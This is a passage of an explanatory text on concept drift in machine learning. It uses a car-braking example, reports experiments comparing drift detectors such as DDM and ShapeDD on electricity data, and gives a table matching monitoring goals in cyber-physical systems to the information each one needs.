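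The loss can also rise while the relation stays the same. If a car always brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/12, where v is its speed. A straight line fitted between 10 and 15 m/s is accurate there to about half a metre. If the driver moves to faster roads and travels at 25 m/s, the line gives 39.6 m but the car needs 52.1 m, an error of 12.5 m, although the brakes work as before. A new line would fit the higher speeds, but no single line fits both ranges.

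In experiments by Hinder and colleagues, detectors that track the loss were unreliable. The same combination of detector and model scored 0.99 on one artificial dataset and 0.00 on another, where 1 means finding every change in the relation without a false alarm. On electricity data, DDM with a nearest-neighbour model found the change in 96% of runs but raised alarms in 5.4 of the 7 stretches without any change. ShapeDD, which looks for changes in the data distribution, found the change in 72% of runs and raised alarms in only 0.2 of those stretches. But the inputs changed at the same time as the relation, so this does not show that ShapeDD can detect a pure concept shift. Hinder and colleagues suggest using such a detector to find possible changes, then testing whether the relation itself has changed.

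A gain in accuracy also does not prove that a detector found a shift. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared models with and without detectors on 11 real or partly real data streams, and ordinary models that learned in batches often did better than those with detectors. On electricity prices, repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time, while a simple classifier that restarted whenever DDM raised an alarm was right 82.4% of the time. They conclude that a yes-or-no alarm is not enough, because some shifts are irrelevant, and recommend methods that identify changes people can act on.

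### Which goal suits which use

*One or Two Things We Know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes keeping a model accurate from monitoring a system for faults. Tracking the model's loss is reasonable for maintaining accuracy but generally unsuitable for detecting faults, because a fault may not affect the loss. Cyber-physical systems also need a monitor for immediate danger.

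| Purpose | What to monitor | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision in the next few seconds | Predicted safety violations | Accurate positions of the car and obstacles |
| Decide whether a component is still accurate enough | Average loss | Some true outputs |
| Find a fault and choose a repair | The shift and its kind | True outputs, often including the system's next state |
| Check the camera that a safety monitor relies on | Disagreement with another measurement | An independent sensor, such as radar |

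A car can run several of these monitors and respond differently to each. A predicted collision calls for immediate braking. Signs of worn brakes call for a visit to the workshop, and for longer following distances until then.
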